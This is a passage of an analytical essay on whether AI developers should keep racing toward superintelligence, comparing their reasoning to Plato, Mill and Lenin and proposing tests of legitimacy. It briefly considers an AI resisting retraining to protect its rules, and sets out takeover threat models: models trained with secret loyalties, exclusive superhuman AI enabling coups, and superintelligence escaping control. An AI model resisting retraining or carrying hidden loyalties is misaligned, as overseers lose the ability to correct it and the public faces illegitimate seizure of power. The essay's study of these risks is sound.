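The optimist should reject a permanent stop unless it would raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to at least 40%, which is a lot to expect of one company. A trial pause like the one Irving proposes would need to raise that chance only to about 18%. The pessimist has little faith in the fallback, so even a permanent stop is worthwhile if it raises the chance to a little over 15%. All these figures are invented. If rivals slowed down because the leader had stopped pressing them, l could even be negative, and stopping would help whether or not a global pause followed.

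The deepest disagreement is about f. Alexander thinks that AI models partly inherit human virtue because they learn by imitating people, which Mowshowitz considers highly misleading. Both think success would mean developers combining ordinary safety methods until AI can take over alignment research. But Mowshowitz warns that the methods might not work, companies might apply them badly, or people might have disastrous plans for an AI that does what they want. If there were an independent 50% chance of avoiding each of these failures, the chance of avoiding all three would be 12.5%.

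People also disagree about how much harm a pause would do if it turned out to be unnecessary. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks the harm from stopping AI too little is far greater than from stopping it too much. She thinks a halted field is very unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time, because people would not forget something so valuable. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Bostrom's estimate of how many people would die while waiting is a serious reply, though a weaker one if the pause is short. Her argument also concerns a halt to AI development in general, whereas a company that stops alone has to worry about who will overtake it.

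### Disagreements about duty

Better evidence would not end the whole dispute. Suppose everyone agreed that a careful developer reduces the total risk from 30% to 29% by staying in the race. Alexander's reasoning implies that the developer should not have to stop. Buterin's reasoning would also require it to ask whether it would accept the same conduct from a developer it distrusted. Pace's analogies suggest that reducing the total risk does not give anyone the right to build the device.

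If everyone agreed that stopping alone would reduce the total risk, there would be little left to argue about. Alexander argues for letting careful companies continue because stopping would damage the fallback, and he does not claim that they have a right to build AI that endangers the world. The moral disagreement therefore matters only if a developer reduces the danger by taking part, and the developer's critics can dispute whether it does without first persuading anyone to accept their moral views.

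Employees and companies may also have different duties. Even if Alexander is right about all the facts, he has shown at most that Coxon was not obliged to resign. Coxon would still be free to leave under Williams's defence of George, because people don't have to give their working lives to a project they think is gravely wrong just because a replacement might be worse. A company cannot appeal to integrity as easily. It has no life of its own for a commitment to shape, and its decision to stop or continue affects far more people than one researcher's resignation. It therefore has to pay more attention to the results. If it continues because it expects better results, it should be able to show outsiders why.

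## Philosopher-kings, vanguards and empires: older arguments for giving power to the better party

A developer that keeps building because it expects to get better results than its rivals would is deciding for everyone based on its own judgement. Arguments for letting a few people do this are older than AI. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. John Stuart Mill defended despotism over peoples he thought unready for liberty. Lenin's party governed in the name of workers who he believed could not discover their own deepest interests without help.

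### Plato's philosophers

In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a perfect city whose kings are its best philosophers and bravest warriors. Plato compares an ordinary city to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they call the one man who knows it a useless stargazer. Plato argues that ruling, too, requires knowledge, and that few people can acquire it. His rulers study mathematics and philosophy for years, then spend fifteen years in lesser offices, and take charge only at fifty, if they have passed every test.

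Plato relied on more than training. His guardians own almost nothing, so they cannot profit from office, and his philosophers would rather study than rule. They agree to rule partly because, as Socrates explains, the heaviest penalty for refusing is being ruled by someone worse. Sam Altman expressed much the same thought about Google in a 2015 email to Elon Musk.

The citizens of Plato's ideal city have no way to remove its philosopher-kings. Plato expected even this city to decay, because its rulers would eventually make mistakes in producing their successors. Power would then pass to people who loved honour, and later to people who loved money.

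### Mill's despots

Mill, a leading defender of free speech and representative government, worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In a passage from *On Liberty* (1859) that *John Stuart Mill on Benevolent Dictators* reproduces, he excluded children and "backward states of society" from his principle of liberty. He thought despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded.

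Two years later, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, Mill observed that advanced nations already dominated many of the others and would soon dominate nearly all of them. He concluded that the important problem was how to make such rule good for its subjects. A developer reasons in much the same way when it regards powerful AI as inevitable and wants to be the one to build it well.

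Mill called rulers of dependencies "selfish usurpers" if they did not even try to improve their subjects' lives and prepare them for something better. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he wrote that peoples he considered barbarous had no rights as nations except to treatment that would fit them for nationhood "at the earliest possible period". He named no date, and left the ruling country to judge when its subjects were ready. Britain ruled India until 1947, 86 years after he published his chapter on dependencies.

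The same chapter contains some of the best objections to Mill's own position. Foreign rulers, he writes, do not share the feelings of the people they govern. They depend on local informants and tend to trust the most submissive ones. Even conscientious officials answer to the public in their own country instead of the people they govern, which Mill considers a very different way to govern. An American AI developer has a similar problem, because it answers to its investors, its staff and the American government for a risk that people in Brazil and Kenya also bear.

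### Lenin's party

Lenin, in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), argued that workers left to themselves would form unions, fight their employers and demand better labour laws, but would not arrive at socialism. Educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, had developed socialist theory, so socialists had to bring it to the workers "from without". Lenin also ruled out neutrality, insisting that the only choice was between bourgeois and socialist ideology and that anyone who belittled socialist ideology strengthened bourgeois ideology.

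Scholars disagree about how much of the later dictatorship was already present in this text. Tony Cliff, a British Marxist, thought that Lenin had exaggerated the contrast between what workers do spontaneously and what they do consciously, and that Lenin later admitted it. A 1995 article, *Consciousness from without*, defends Lenin's claim as compatible with the Marxist principle that workers must free themselves. Lenin was also writing for a movement in Russia whose members the police kept arresting, which would have made an open and democratic party very hard to run.

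Lenin was already governing when he wrote his pamphlet *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920). A Central Committee of nineteen directed the party's 611,000 members, who made up well under 1% of the population, and no state institution decided an important question without the committee's guidance. Lenin conceded that this looked like a "full-fledged 'oligarchy'". But he thought it absurd to contrast rule by leaders with rule by the masses, and hopelessly muddled to ask whether the party or the class held the dictatorship, because parties lead classes and leaders run parties. He argued that anyone who weakened party discipline even slightly was helping the bourgeoisie. He expected classes to survive for years after the revolution and gave no date for the end of the dictatorship.

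Lenin cited the election of November 1917, in which the Bolsheviks won 9 million votes and the Mensheviks 700,000, as a sign that his party had beaten its Menshevik rivals among the workers. But 9 million was about a quarter of the total. The Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with strong support among peasants, won far more. Lenin's government dissolved the elected assembly after a single meeting, and his party kept power until 1991.

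### The shared steps

The three arguments share four steps with the better-developer argument. Bertrand Russell's case for threatening the Soviet Union with war follows much the same pattern.

| Step | Plato | Mill | Lenin | Better-developer argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are supreme | How people should live | The progress of whole peoples | The liberation of the working class | The survival of humanity |
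| We understand them best | Philosophers know the good | Advanced nations have more experience | The party has a scientific theory | Careful developers know the dangers |
| Worse people will otherwise rule | Ignorant politicians | Local despots | The bourgeoisie | Careless companies or dictatorships |
| Our power will be temporary or used for all | Used for the whole city, with no end date | Ends when the people are ready | Ends when classes disappear | The winner will make AI safe and share its benefits |

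Higher stakes make it more important to decide correctly whether to enter the race, but they don't by themselves make entering more likely to be right. The number of lives at stake would multiply both sides of the break-even condition, D < w(R − M), so it cancels out. The stakes do matter when they are weighed against something else, such as people's right to refuse a risk. In January 2026, Amodei warned against the attitude that "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake!" He was worried about heavy-handed regulation, but the warning applies equally to building a dangerous system.

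The developers make a more modest claim to superior understanding than Plato made for his philosophers or Lenin for his party. Anthropic has said that nobody knows how to align very powerful AI, so it claims only to be more careful than its rivals, and outsiders can check some of its precautions. But a company can know how AI models fail without knowing how much risk humanity should accept, whereas Plato's philosophers were supposed to know what was good for the city as well as how to run it.

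The fear that worse people will take power is harder to justify for AI than for politics. Every city needs a government, so if good people refuse office, others will hold it, whereas nobody has to build superintelligence. Mill's case is a closer match, because people could also have stopped the spread of empire. He described it as a general tendency of the age, although Britain, the largest empire, was responsible for much of it.

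The comparison is least fair to developers on the question of whether they seek power. Philosopher-kings, colonial governors and the Bolsheviks all meant to govern, whereas an AI company sells a product that customers can refuse, and could sincerely want nothing more. But if it built an obedient superintelligence before anyone else, it would have enormous power whether or not it wanted it, and would need a plan for giving that power up.

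### Colascione's comparison

In 2026 the commentator Daniel Colascione compared Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* with Lenin's 1920 pamphlet. He quoted Lenin's attack on German communists who wanted to leave the established trade unions because reactionaries led them, and to set up a pure Workers' Union instead. Lenin replied that leaving would abandon millions of workers to those leaders, who would be grateful to see the communists go.

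Alexander makes a similar case against asking careful researchers to leave AI companies, since less careful ones would then have more influence. Both he and Lenin think their more radical allies are harming the cause to protect their own purity. Vitalik Buterin also mentioned Lenin when criticising Alexander's fallback plan for the careful companies.

Still, the comparison is one reader's interpretation, and the reasoning Lenin and Alexander share is common outside politics. A nurse might stay at a badly run hospital because her replacement would be worse. Lenin also wanted communists to remain in the unions, by trickery and illegal methods if necessary, and to drive out the existing leaders. Alexander recommends no such tactics, and his first choice is an agreement between governments. The more important similarity is that Alexander's fallback also leaves a few people to act for everyone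 at the decisive moment.

### Being right and being the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund offered an objection that applies even if the better party is in fact better. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that there are better and worse answers to political questions, that some people know the answers better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund grants the first two but rejects the third, asking anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

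A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to choose his dinner. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He also worries that any group chosen for its knowledge may share biases that nobody has noticed. This is a serious worry about the frontier developers, because they recruit from the same few universities and from one another.

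A company that exposes people to the danger of a superintelligence escaping control has decided for them more completely than most governments can, because people can disobey an order but cannot opt out of this danger. A developer such as Anthropic can answer that it is not claiming to be anyone's boss, since nobody has to obey it, but it would still be making this decision for them.

The best reply to Estlund is that emergencies sometimes justify acting without authorisation. Estlund himself describes a flight attendant who, while trying to help the injured after a plane crash, tells a passenger to do as she says. The passenger refuses to accept her authority, but Estlund thinks the passenger has a duty to obey anyway, because withholding consent would be wrong. In a related example from 1978, the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin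 and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts permissibly but owes the owner compensation.

These examples are persuasive because of details that the AI race lacks. Everyone can see that the plane has crashed, and there is no time to vote. The flight attendant did not cause the crash, her instructions put nobody in greater danger, and her authority ends when the rescuers arrive. AI developers helped create the emergency they cite, and their remedy is to build another dangerous system. The emergency has also lasted for years, during which legislatures have met many times.

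The reply would be much stronger in a more extreme case. Suppose a reckless company was days from launching a system that would probably kill everyone, and no government would act. A careful developer might then be justified in disabling that system without permission. But the emergency would justify only the least dangerous action that stopped the launch, and it would not show that the developer had been right to race for the previous five years.

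The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency power but limited it. The Senate normally asked for a dictator and a consul named one, so the man who received the power had not declared the emergency himself. He could hold office for no more than six months. This worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life. An AI developer that declares an emergency, chooses itself to deal with it and decides when it is over has none of these limits.

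### What the resemblance proves

An argument can be right even if Lenin used something like it. The flight attendant could also truthfully say that lives are at stake, that she knows what to do, that an untrained passenger might otherwise take charge and that her authority is temporary.

The resemblance is useful as evidence about how often people who reason this way are mistaken, or change once they have power. The promise to use power only temporarily is especially weak evidence, because sincere and insincere people both make it. Suppose that 30% of groups seeking great power for good ends would eventually give it up. If all of these promise to do so, and 90% of the others make the same promise, the chance that a group that has promised will keep its word is

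0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 32%.

The promise has hardly changed the estimate. Suppose instead that a group gives outsiders a working way to remove it from power, and that all sincere groups but only 20% of the others would do this. The chance that the group is sincere is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a fair sample to provide real ones, because people remember Lenin better than the many officials who used emergency powers and then gave them up.

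Even without counting cases, there is reason to expect trouble, because the party in power decides when to give it up. Mill's ruling country decides when its subjects are ready for liberty, and Lenin's party decides when the transition is over. Each can treat opposition as a sign that the people have not yet learned enough. A developer that plans to share control once the world is "ready" can postpone in the same way, and can treat its critics' alarm as another reason to wait.

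### Soldiers who gave power back

Sometimes the better side wins and keeps its promise. On 25 April 1974 a group of junior officers, the Armed Forces Movement, overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for more than four decades. They promised in their published programme that there would be an elected assembly within a year. The Portuguese voted on the first anniversary of the coup, with a turnout above 90%, and the assembly wrote a democratic constitution.

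Not all the officers gave up power gladly. Some encouraged people to cast blank ballots, which they could have read as support for continued military leadership, but only about 7% of votes were blank or invalid. A council of officers kept the power to block laws until 1982, but Portugal still became a stable democracy.

This is probably the closest history comes to a good outcome for the Mexican militia that Pace imagined, although the Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship and his militia overthrows a legitimate government. The officers had announced a date, so everyone could check whether they kept to it. They were also divided among themselves, and political parties could bring large crowds out against them. A developer in sole control of a superintelligence might face no such opposition.

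Mill's own chapter includes a less voluntary case, in which Britain gave its settler colonies control of their internal affairs. Mill admits that it took a Canadian rebellion to change British policy. He compares Britain to an older brother who bullies the younger ones out of habit until one of them fights back. The new freedom went mainly to colonists of European descent, not to the peoples whose land they had taken. In both Portugal and Canada, people outside the ruling group could still make it hard for the rulers to keep power.

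### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) how AI could remove that protection. Anyone trying to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse to help. If AI can do their work, a small group may need almost no one else's help.

The report identifies three routes to such a coup:

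- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president might build an army of machines that obeyed only the president, whatever the law required.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into AI systems that others go on to use. An executive might build it into a model that the armed forces later adopted, and the model might help to train successors with the same hidden loyalty.
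- A few people could have sole access to abilities that are useful in a coup, such as military planning and hacking. With millions of copies of a superhuman system, they could prepare in secret while everyone else relied on weaker models.

The third route is a particular problem for the better-developer argument. When a careful developer gains a longer lead for safety work, its leaders also spend longer as the only people with the strongest AI. Holding back a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has the same side effect. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers give several independent parties access to powerful abilities, check models for secret loyalties and make rules against helping with coups. A developer could still keep a dangerous model from the public if outside evaluators and more than one branch of government could see what the developer was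 doing.

Anthropic included such a rule in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if the company itself asks. It gives the same reason as the Forethought report, that seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those seeking power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. Claude must never assist the most flagrant attempts to take control of a society, and must use its judgement in less obvious cases.

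This is an unusual restriction for a company to put on its own product, and it would probably make a crude attempt at a coup harder. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude, so a person who wanted to misuse the company's power could try to train a model without the rule. Some specialised models already fall outside the constitution. Anthropic also tells Claude that if the company behaves very badly, Claude should stop helping but should not deceive or sabotage its developers, or resist retraining. An AI that resisted retraining might protect the rule against its makers, but nobody could then correct its mistakes. The rule is therefore a useful safeguard only if people outside Anthropic can check that it remains in place.

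### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People who cannot trust one another with a superintelligence might be tempted to let it decide, as a kind of philosopher-king. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were speaking out against this. Critics have called the idea "handoverism".

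Amodei answered that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he notes that advocates of autocracy since ancient Greece have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make. He doubts they were right. He writes that even if they were, nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and the same objection applies to government by AI.

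He distinguishes governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks AI should do more such jobs where the benefits justify it, but he wants limits on using AI to build its successors. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements, apart from a slide in a 2023 company presentation that seemed to lean the other way. But he doubts that any company has a workable alternative to handing over control. He knows of only one plan that avoids it without being at least as bad in some other way, which is not to build superintelligence. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, also rejects handing over control. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy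 AI to monitor other AI. His plan requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set one.

A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that organisations that commit to AI tend to succeed and then hand it more and more of their work. Each step may be sensible on its own. But if AI does all the research, advises on every decision and checks its own work, human approval may become a formality. Amodei's distinction is clear in principle, but a company that must keep up with its rivals could fail to maintain it.

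His principle also creates a difficulty for Anthropic's strategy. If legitimacy matters more than security, a company needs some legitimate authority to expose everyone to the risk of superintelligence, even if it can show that building it before its rivals would make the world safer. Amodei can reply that Anthropic obeys the law and asks for more regulation. That gives it a better claim than a company that does neither, but no legislature has yet decided whether anyone should build superintelligence.

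### Tests for a claim to act for everyone

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato had taught people to ask who should rule, when they should ask how to prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. For AI, this means judging a developer by what would happen if its leaders turned out to be worse than they seem.

Consent counts for something only if the people giving it could have refused. A public consultation that a developer may ignore does not meet this standard, nor does a vote among companies already building AI. If a legislature was free to prohibit development but passed a law permitting it within stated limits, that law would meet the standard for the country's citizens. People elsewhere would also need a say, perhaps through an agreement between their governments. Nobody could get consent from every person alive, and requiring it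 would give each person a veto.

An outside check works if someone independent of the developer can stop it without its cooperation. Evaluators who can publish a warning but not delay a launch are a useful but partial check. Evaluators also need to know what is happening inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, has asked the American government to require reports on how far developers have automated their own research.

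The harder a decision would be to undo if it proved to be a mistake, the stronger the consent and outside checks should be beforehand. A developer can restart a paused training run, although nobody can bring back people who died during the pause while waiting for a cure. It may be impossible to recall a superintelligence once it has escaped or its owner has used it to take control.

A developer that says its special power will be temporary should set a date for giving it up. It could promise, for example, that six months after gaining a decisive lead it will transfer control of its strongest system to a public body named in advance. The developer's power should end automatically on that date unless the public body grants an extension because the work needs longer, and the body should already hold any keys or passwords it needs to take over, because by then the developer may be too powerful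 for anyone to force it to keep its promise.
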